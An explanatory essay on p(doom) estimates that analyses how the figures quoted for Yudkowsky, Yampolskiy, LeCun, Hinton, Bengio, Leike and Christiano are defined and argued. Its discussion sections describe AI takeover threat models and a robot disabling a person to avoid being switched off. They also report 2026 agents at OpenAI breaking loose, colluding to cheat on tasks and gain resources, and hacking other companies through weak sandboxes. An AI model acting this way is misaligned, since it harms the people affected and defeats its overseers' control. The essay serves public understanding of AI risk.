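# P(doom) figures stated by AI researchers, from Yudkowsky to LeCun

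## What a p(doom) figure measures

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Some people count only human extinction as doom, while others include any permanent loss of human control over the future, even if people survive. Public lists attribute figures to well-known AI researchers that range from less than 0.01% to more than 99.9%. The figures differ partly because the researchers disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

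The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have coined the expression in May 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. Tyler, a sceptic, used it to cover every kind of apocalypse. He wondered why people kept setting p(doom) too high, and suspected that frightening numbers attract attention. The expression remained shorthand within that community until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's most respected scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the dangers of AI. Late that year Business Insider described the term as "sweeping the tech world". It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

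P(doom) is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly someone believes something, rather than a measured frequency. A person who gives 20% regards the catastrophe as about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws the contrast with John Graunt, a London merchant who found from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but no such records exist for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost every mental task. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* defines the term as the chance that a catastrophe happens, so the word "doom" does not imply that people cannot prevent it.

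These credences are often very rough. Many of the people listed in AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, last updated in December 2023, warned that their number varied from day to day or was a quick guess. If someone says 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and those odds could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the probability could be anywhere from about 1% (odds of 1 to 90) to about 53% (odds of 10 to 9).

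A rough number can still be useful if readers know what it refers to. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, wants forecasters to tie their forecasts to something objective and set a deadline. Many p(doom) figures come with neither. Harford adds that waiting for a deadline to pass is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

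### Four things to know before comparing figures

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that the term can refer to very different probabilities. It might mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most mental work), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. King estimated that there were about ten other possible meanings. Each probability depends on different disputed questions. For example, whether today's language models can ever become AGI matters a lot for the chance of dying within ten years, but hardly at all for the chance of dying once superintelligence exists.

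Most of the ambiguity in a p(doom) figure goes away once the speaker states the event, the period in which it must happen, the conditions assumed, and whether the figure already accounts for other people's opinions.

P(doom) commonly refers to one of three events: extinction, AI takeover or existential catastrophe. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the three and covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, so nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. Takeover and extinction could happen together, but each could also happen without the other. AI could rule over living humans, and a group of people could cause extinction with a pathogen that AI helped them design.

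One person's p(doom) can vary twentyfold depending on which events count as doom. AI Impacts reproduces an early breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which the routes to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 add up to about 25%. He gave 13% to a rogue AI taking sole control, 7% to people causing an existential catastrophe through the abuse of animals or digital minds even though AI broadly shares human values, and 4% to a group of people using AI to seize the world. Human extinction makes up only 1.2 percentage points of the total.

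A commenter under King's post imagined two people who both think humanity will very probably lose control of its future and both doubt that AI will kill everyone. One takes p(doom) to mean loss of control and says 90%, while the other takes it to mean extinction and says 5%, so they think they disagree. *Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong discussion, describes the opposite confusion, in which two people give the same figure but one expects AI to kill everybody and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which no one dies.

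The time horizons of p(doom) figures vary as much as the events they cover. AI Impacts lists estimates for the period to 2070, the period to 2120 and the next 50 years, and King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time in the indefinite future. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* observed that someone who considers current language models a dead end, but expects true AGI to be very hard to control, can give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The horizon matters less to someone who expects AI to gain overwhelming power soon after AGI arrives, because on that view nearly all the danger falls within a few years.

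Conditions are easier to miss. A conditional figure assumes something first, such as that somebody builds superintelligence, and speakers often leave the assumption out. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate from 2021, which AI Impacts sets out step by step, shows how much can hang on it. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and act strategically: 65%.
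2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Building systems that do not seek power against their developers' wishes proves much harder than building ones that do but look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion in damage: 65%.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

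Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps gives about 5%. The same probabilities give about 8% if the first step has happened, and about 25% if the first three have. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Nate Soares, who works with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the same six steps in 2021 and got 77%. Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5% are for the same event, time horizon and conditions, so the gap between them is a real disagreement about AI.

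A p(doom) figure depends on how hard people try to prevent the catastrophe, and this condition deserves more attention than it gets. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a middling effort and 10–20% with the best effort. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to single figures for this reason. It argues that a high figure means something very different when the forecaster thinks the world can't prevent the disaster than when the forecaster thinks it can but won't. The page warns that if listeners mistake the second belief for the first, the forecast could help to fulfil itself.

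An independent figure is what someone believes from their own reasoning, before giving weight to other people's opinions, and an all-things-considered figure is what they believe afterwards. Either kind can allow for likely efforts at prevention. A researcher whose own arguments lead to 60% might settle on 30% if most of her equally well-informed colleagues say 10% and she cannot explain why they would all be wrong. Hinton has given figures of both kinds, which is why he can appear in one list at 10–20% and in another at more than 50%. The all-things-considered figure is the natural one to use when deciding what to do, but it is a poor guide to how many people have separately reasoned their way to a high number, because people who defer to one another end up with similar figures whatever their arguments were.

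King wanted people to drop the term. He argued that most listeners find explicit probabilities odd, and that attaching one to an odd claim gives them an excuse to dismiss both. He also thought a high p(doom) had become a badge of membership in a subculture. He labelled the post as speculation and offered no evidence about how audiences react. One commenter replied that without probabilities the argument is reduced to the observation that all technologies are risky and we are still alive. The complaint about ambiguity is much stronger, but it applies only to figures given without saying which events they cover, and King himself advised specifying the exact events when talking to people who understand probability.

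### Two conversions

Some apparent disagreements disappear with a little arithmetic. The numbers in both examples that follow are invented.

People who hold the same view of the risk may state different p(doom) figures because they have different periods in mind. If the risk is a constant 10% per decade, the chance of getting through one decade is 0.9, and the risk over *T* years is 1 − 0.9^(*T*/10). That is about 1% for one year, 27% for 30 years and 65% for a century. People can also state the same figure for different levels of risk. In 2020 Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gave 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Spread evenly, that is about 1% per decade, a tenth of the risk meant by someone who gives 10% for the next decade.

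The weak point is the assumption that the rate of risk is constant. If the danger peaks in the years just after superintelligence arrives and then fades, a person can give 10% for the next decade and 12% for the century without contradiction. Converting a person's figure to another time horizon requires knowing when they expect the danger to come, which people seldom specify.

Suppose a person sees a 90% risk of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance that anyone does. The overall risk from superintelligence is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Two people who agree on both estimates could still state different figures, if one gives the 90% conditional risk and the other the 45% overall risk. Weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe, and a 2% risk in the worlds without superintelligence would add one percentage point to the total. Ord's figures have the same structure. AI Impacts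 lists him at 20% if something more intelligent than humans appears this century, alongside his 10% overall, and the two are consistent if the chance of its appearing is about one half.

### The figures as public lists quote them

Seven names come up again and again. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize in physics, and LeCun was until recently chief AI scientist at Meta. Jan Leike helps to lead research at Anthropic on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Wikipedia's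 table gave these figures and dates in December 2026:

| Name | Figure | Listed date |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | >95% | none |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9%–99.999999% | none |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (all-things-considered); >50% (independent) | 27 June 2024 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 15 July 2023 |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% | 12 July 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | 3 May 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | <0.01% | 7 April 2024 |

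A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *P(doom)* page gives no dates for Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's figures, so a reader cannot tell that they are more than two years old. The reference for Yudkowsky's figure is Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric*, published on 7 December 2023. Leike's figure has the same reference but is dated 12 July, apparently because the month and day were swapped. Yampolskiy's range combines two statements from 2024 that are further apart than they look, since 99.9% leaves humanity one chance in a thousand and 99.999999% leaves it one in a hundred million.

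The table's most misleading entry is for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It gives only a range, 5–50%, and the date May 2025, which is when a Wikipedia editor looked up the source, a 2011 interview. Legg had been asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

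Other rows omit the event being estimated. Christiano's 50%, still listed in December 2026, more than three years after he gave it, rounds up his 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as giving 20% for the death of most humans in the same period, so reading the 50% as a probability of extinction overstates his estimate by a factor of more than two. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%, but that range comes from a remark about other people's estimates. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%, supposing that very powerful AI came soon.

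A listed figure can also change when the person's estimate hasn't. The March 2026 copy listed Bengio at 50%, and by December editors had changed this to 20%, citing the same July 2023 article. Bengio had said "around, like, 20 percent". The 50% was his estimate of the chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, which was one of the inputs to the 20%.

LeCun's row in Wikipedia's table has the weakest support. Its source is TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which printed the figure without quoting LeCun or saying when he gave it, and referred readers to an online list for more numbers. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, keeps a *List of p(doom) values* that gives the same comparison as TechRadar beside LeCun's name, that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Wikipedia may therefore be citing an article that took its number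 from another list. PauseAI warns readers that definitions differ and that time horizons are often missing, but it ranks the researchers' credences in the same column as Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping, whose risks one can calculate or count.

AI Impacts built a better list, with a column for what each person was estimating. That column is useful for interpreting figures like those of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In 2023 he gave a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. Wikipedia lists him at 5–50% in October 2026, depending on the definition of doom, for all the ways humans might doom themselves with AI as one of the causes. He may well have become more worried in between, but we can't tell from these numbers because the two estimates cover different outcomes.

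## Figures that follow from an argument: Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and LeCun

The most extreme figures come from people who are confident of an important claim about advanced AI. Yudkowsky is convinced that a superintelligence built with today's methods would have the wrong goals and would win any conflict with humans. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence forever, and LeCun thinks that AI will not want to dominate people unless someone gives it that desire. Anyone who is sure of one of these claims will give a figure close to 0% or 100%, so the figures are only as reliable as the arguments for the claims.

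### Yudkowsky: above 95%

The "above 95%" on the public lists seems to come from journalists, not from Yudkowsky's own writing. In a *New York Times* profile of September 2025, which DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, the reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. The profile includes no deadline. Hinton has attributed a figure of 99.999% to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares correct this on the *If Anyone Builds It* website and say that so much confidence would be "insane".

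AI Impacts lists Yudkowsky at about 100% for AGI "killing literally everyone", which is an interpretation of his June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Research leaders at his institute, MIRI, have written that the chance of human extinction is "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term. They give no timeframe, but MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* implies a rough one, since the institute writes there that it would be surprised if superintelligence were more than twenty years away.

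In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. They do not claim that someone is bound to build one, and they want an international treaty to prevent it.

Their argument begins with training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside an AI to earn a better score. Engineers don't write the AI's behaviour line by line, and many different goals could lead it to score equally well. The analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI rewarded for being helpful might likewise end up wanting something only loosely connected with helpfulness. Once it had more options, it might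 find ways of getting this that don't involve people.

Almost any goal such an AI had would be easier to achieve with more energy and raw materials. Humans use both, and they might also switch the AI off or build a rival to it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would have reason to get rid of us even if it didn't hate us, and that it would succeed. They don't claim to know how, but a chess player can also be confident of losing to a much stronger program without being able to predict its moves.

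The last step in the argument is that humanity gets no second try. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. But a safety method for AI has to work the first time anyone builds a system capable of killing everyone, and engineers can only test it beforehand on weaker systems. The book compares this to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

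A person must be more than 98% sure of each of these three steps, given the steps before it, to get above 95%. At 90% each, the result is about 73%. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation because one can make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, but it shows how little doubt his figure allows. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts the thesis but adds "probably" before "dies". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, put his own p(doom) at 70% that month.

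Christiano had already explained in 2022 why he thought such confidence was unwarranted. His essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" responded to "AGI Ruin", which makes much the same case as the book. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that people have to get alignment right on the first try that really matters. But he argued that researchers can learn useful things before then, by producing small versions of the same failures in weaker systems and finding out which remedies work.

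Christiano also thought evolution was a weak analogy, because people can deliberately shape how they train an AI. He preferred to compare training with animal breeding, and found it quite plausible that humans carefully bred to be friendly and accept correction would turn out that way. He also expected AI to do a great deal of research, including some on alignment, well before it could overpower humanity. Checking research is usually much easier than producing it. He concluded that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but asserts things far more confidently than his arguments justify.

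Christiano's point about experiments is the most damaging. Having one try makes failure very likely only if we can learn little about stronger AI by testing weaker AI, and that claim needs its own evidence. His reply still leaves a great deal of risk, and he has since become more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warned in November 2026 of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

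The reviewer Clara Collier objected that the book's case depends on AI improving itself explosively, and that the authors do not explain why they expect this. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the core arguments work even if AI improves fairly slowly. That seems right for the argument about who would win a conflict, since an AI that took twenty years to surpass us would still have surpassed us. It is less convincing for the argument that we get only one try, because slow progress would give researchers many more intermediate systems to learn from.

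In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables and analogies in place of evidence. Yudkowsky also used an analogy when a *New York Times* reporter asked whether progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models had changed his view. He compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs. But no one has yet observed a superintelligence in action, as people have with falling rocks.

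In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed how the book had held up a year after its publication. They give most space to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources, and were hacking other companies by July.

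These incidents support the first step of the book's argument, since OpenAI did not want its agents to do any of this. They are less informative about the other two steps. The agents did not defeat humanity, and outside investigators could study what had gone wrong, which is the kind of learning from smaller failures that Christiano expected. But the learning was slow. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that OpenAI said nothing until the end of July, and that the public learned only in August how much worse things had been than the first announcements implied.

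Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) figures. He and Soares want separate figures for different responses by society, and they complain on the book's website that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers like baseball cards. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he also argues that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI works, that most have no training in putting probabilities on their beliefs, and that forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. He thinks the figure has become a kind of astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

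One commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* replied that it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, especially for someone as opinionated about it as Yudkowsky. The objection is fair, although the title of his book implies a very high probability even without a number. The exact number matters little to his recommendation, because he and Soares think even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately.

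### Yampolskiy: 99.9% and higher

Yampolskiy's higher figure, 99.999999%, comes from a post on X in March 2024. The post linked to PauseAI's list and specified neither an event nor a deadline. The lower figure comes from a conversation with Lex Fridman that June. Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Business Insider reported the figure as 99.9% within that period.

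When the podcaster Joe Rogan mentioned the 99.9% figure in July 2025, Yampolskiy said it was another way of saying that we can't control superintelligence indefinitely. He had argued in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* that people cannot fully follow the reasoning of a system much more complex than they are, or predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. He also argued that they cannot prove such a system safe once and for all, because any program that checks it needs checking too.

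Yampolskiy has also argued that complete control of AI is logically impossible. Suppose someone orders an AI to disobey. Whether it obeys the order or refuses, it has disobeyed. The puzzle proves that no AI can carry out every possible order. But it does not rule out an AI that fails to carry out some orders and still never causes a catastrophe, and humanity could survive alongside such an AI.

Yampolskiy relies mostly on a simpler argument about time. He told Fridman that safe superintelligence would be like a perpetual motion machine. Its developers would have to produce the most complex software ever made without a single serious bug, and keep it that way while it learned, modified itself and malicious people attacked it. A small risk that never goes away eventually becomes a near-certainty. At a constant 1% per year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

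Over a century, however, a risk of 1% per year leaves a 37% chance of survival. To get a 99.9% chance of disaster in that time, Yampolskiy needs a risk of about 6.7% every year, and to get 99.999999% he needs about 17%. So even if nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, it doesn't follow that disaster is nearly certain within the period Fridman asked about.

The calculation also assumes that the danger never fades. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first year and then halves every year, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The yearly risks add up to only 20%, so the chance of surviving forever is at least 80%. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives about 81%. Almost all the danger comes in the first few years.

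The chance of survival levels off above zero only if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, always 10% divided by the number of the year, the chance of survival still shrinks towards zero, because the yearly risks add up without limit. But it shrinks very slowly, and would be about 47% after 1,000 years.

The risk might fall quickly if the first superintelligence were trustworthy and helped people make later ones safe, or if governments stopped anyone from building more. Yampolskiy expects otherwise, because developers keep releasing new versions and each one brings new ways to fail. His view is reasonable if many companies keep racing, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, which no theorem about control can establish.

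Yampolskiy also has to allow for the chance that he is wrong. If there is a 5% chance that his argument is wrong and humanity survives, his p(doom) cannot be higher than 95%. A figure of 99.999999% leaves one chance in a hundred million for all the ways humanity might survive, including an error in his reasoning, an unexpected technical solution and a worldwide ban. Very few arguments about the future deserve that much trust. By the standard Yudkowsky and Soares apply to 99.999%, this figure is a thousand times worse, because it leaves only a thousandth as much room for error.

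### LeCun: below 0.01%

LeCun's 0.01% is second-hand, and the asteroid comparison on PauseAI's list suggests an even lower number. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century. That is 0.0001%, a hundredth of the figure listed for LeCun. Neither the 0.01% nor the asteroid comparison gives a timeframe for AI risk. LeCun's general position is clear, however. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

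LeCun's oldest argument is that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives. They argued that AI did not evolve this way, so it will have no such drives unless someone builds them in.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun in an online debate that year with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, it delivers the coffee 99% of the time when it leaves the person alone and every time when it disables the person first. The robot has no survival instinct and no interest in power, but its best plan is to disable the person because it can't fetch coffee while switched off.

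LeCun replied that no sensible engineer would build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards. In Russell's example, a safeguard could be a penalty for disabling people. If a delivered coffee is worth 1 point and disabling the person raises the robot's expected score by 0.01, any penalty above 0.01 makes it better for the robot to leave the person alone. But the penalty covers only the kinds of interference that the engineer thought of. LeCun answered that engineers can add new terms when they see unforeseen bad behaviour. That works well for a coffee robot, but a superintelligence might have reasons to stop them.

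LeCun has since described how he would build in the safeguards. His 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", proposed an AI that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one that best meets its objectives. Engineers would fix some of those objectives permanently, so that the AI could not change them through learning. In August 2025 he named the two main guardrails as submission to humans and empathy, alongside simple rules such as not running people over. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes had objected in 2023 that this plan leaves the hardest part unsolved. Nobody knows how to write "empathy" as a formula that would still have the intended effect when a very capable AI looks for the easiest way to satisfy it.

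The design is only reassuring if companies use it. The leading companies build on language models, which learn by predicting text and have no fixed cost of this kind. LeCun replies that language models won't lead to human-level AI. In lectures in 2023 he argued that they produce text one small piece at a time, and that each piece has some chance *e* of taking the answer off course. An answer of *n* pieces then has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of being correct. For 1,000 pieces and a 1% error rate, that is about 0.004%.

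LeCun's calculation is the same as Yampolskiy's, with pieces of text in place of years. It has the same weakness, because it assumes that the error rate stays constant and that nothing repairs a mistake. Today's models can check and correct their work, and Yudkowsky and colleagues note that by 2025 agents could already automate software tasks that take hours. If LeCun's formula described these agents, they would almost never finish such tasks.

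LeCun has made some allowance for this progress. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that current AI only reproduces what humans already know, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions are awkward because AI researchers spend much of their time on both. An AI good at both could help invent the new kind of system LeCun believes is missing.

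If LeCun had a 5% chance of being wrong about each of his three claims, and the errors were independent, he would have a 0.0125% chance of being wrong about all three, which is close to the figure listed for him. But the errors would probably occur together. If companies reach superintelligence with language models, LeCun will have been wrong about what those models can do, and the resulting systems will also lack the guardrails he was counting on. His reasons therefore support a low figure, but they are much weaker support for one below 0.01%.

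In Seoul he added that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed the cause. AI can become safe in the same way only if the early disasters are small enough to learn from, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether they will be.

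LeCun is also not worried about the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026. He told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the incidents were totally preventable. He blamed leaky, "horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain agents during tests. He may be right about the cause. But in 2019 he argued that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine a goal without adequate safeguards, and he now says many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. The risk can be below 0.01% only if those labs get the safeguards right almost every time.

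## Figures given under uncertainty: Hinton, Bengio, Leike and Christiano

Hinton, Bengio, Leike and Christiano all think AI could cause a catastrophe, but none claims to know whether it will. A figure like Yampolskiy's depends on an argument that others can check, while a middling figure mostly reflects the speaker's uncertainty. Such a figure can change a lot with the wording of the question, even if the speaker has learned nothing new.

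### Hinton: 10–20%, or more than half

Hinton at first refused to estimate the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. When CBS asked him in March 2023, he laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton*, adding only that it was "not inconceivable". By the end of that year, he put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10% if governments did not regulate AI strongly.

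In June 2024 Hinton said that his own reasoning put the existential threat above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. After allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10–20%.

That is a large adjustment. If the other people he had in mind average 5%, Hinton would have to give his own view only about 22% of the weight to get from 50% to 15%, since 0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 is about 15. Deferring that much makes sense if his colleagues have thought about the question as carefully as he has, but it is harder to justify if many of them have barely considered it.

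On BBC radio in December 2024, the former British chancellor Sajid Javid asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about his estimate of a one-in-ten chance of extinction within 30 years. "Not really, 10 to 20," Hinton replied, and when Javid said the number was going up, he answered, "If anything." Hinton had already given 10–20% six months earlier, though newspapers reported the figure as an increase.

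Hinton gave the same range to CBS in April 2025, this time for AI taking over, and called it a wild guess. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he compared AI to a tiger cub, which should worry its owner unless the owner knows it won't turn on them. Hinton almost certainly didn't mean that every takeover ends in extinction, but his guess is too rough to give separate probabilities for takeover and extinction.

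In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate for AI killing everyone, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to work it out. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, in *"AI Godfather" Hinton: AI Disaster Is Getting Closer* (2026), he used to think the catastrophe might come in 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. He did not explain the change.

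Hinton's number has therefore stayed much the same, but he probably now means it to cover ten years instead of 30, which would make his view more alarming. The presenter had asked him about an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% within ten years, and he broadly agreed with it. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over 30 years is about 3.5% per decade, so 10% within one decade is nearly three times the risk.

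The New York Times quoted Hinton in May 2023 on how hard it is to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things, a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated. He has more recently warned that AI could be dangerous even without a bad actor. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Russell illustrated the same problem with his coffee robot. Hinton says that AI systems now mainly pursue whatever goals people give them, not our well-being. In 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby, since a baby is one of the few examples he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But nobody knows how to build such an instinct, and the main difficulty with LeCun's guardrails is that nobody knows how to build them either.

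Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the 10–20% figure in September 2026. On a New York Times podcast, he called it "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That is an exaggeration, but one of Hinton's well-known predictions was wrong. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists.

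Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. He said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody told of a 10% chance of a bus crashing would get on it. He also recalled that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other. He gave no new estimate and was defending his older figure of 10–20% for the coming decades.

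Huang is right that no measurement supports 10–20%, and Hinton has said much the same himself. But no measurement supports confidence that the risk is tiny, either. The exact number matters little, since hardly anyone would board the bus in the example even at 3%. Hinton only needs to show that the risk is too large to ignore, and for that he has to rely on his argument about subgoals rather than the 10–20% figure.

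### Bengio: 20%

Bengio explained some of the reasoning behind his 20% figure to Australia's ABC in July 2023. He put the chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade at 50%, and thought it more likely than not that AI itself, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these probabilities gives more than 25%, which is higher than his own figure.

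Humanity's chance of holding off such attacks lowers the estimate. Bengio thought that chance was good, "maybe 50 per cent". If the second input, the chance that someone or something turns AI against humanity, is between 50% and 100%, the three inputs together give between 12.5% and 25%. A second input of 80% gives exactly 20%, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The 20% figure excludes cases in which human-level AI takes longer than a decade to arrive. Once human-level AI exists, the same inputs give a risk of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If someone had asked Bengio in 2023 about the danger of human-level AI regardless of when it arrived, he might have given a figure up to twice as high, though a later arrival would also leave more time to prepare.

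Bengio has since put less emphasis on the number. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That year he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this work had made him much more optimistic. In October he and Hinton signed an open letter with hundreds of other scientists. Constantin reports that they want a global organisation to decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking abilities, and to log every failure to contain them.

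A promising method lowers the risk only if the leading companies adopt it, and human-level AI now looks likely to arrive sooner than he allowed for in 2023. The 20% on the public lists is his view from more than three years ago, and his later statements don't make clear whether he would raise or lower it.

### Leike: 10–90%

Leike's wide range could mean that his own estimate is unsettled, and might be 10% after one good argument and 90% after another. It could also be the range of estimates he considers defensible, in which case he would think anyone outside it was overconfident. Karnofsky's 10–90% clearly has the second meaning, because he was talking about other people's estimates. Fast Company published Leike's range in December 2023 without enough context to show which he meant.

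If the range is a credence, it still doesn't give the overall probability someone would need to make a decision, because the same range is consistent with different overall probabilities. Suppose Leike thinks the true risk is either 10% or 90%, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. If he considers the two equally likely, his overall probability is 50%. If he thinks the easy case is three times as likely as the hard one, it is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90%, or 30%.

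But the width of the range is informative, because a single figure of 50% doesn't show why someone is uncertain. They may think alignment is like a coin toss, so that further study would gain them nothing. If they instead think it is either easy or hard, they should want to find out which. Leike has worked on this question for years, at DeepMind, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic.

In his essays, Leike leans towards the view that alignment is solvable. In "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach" (December 2022), he argued that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only have to build an AI that is good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to do most of the remaining work, and then check its results. In January 2026 he published "Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable".

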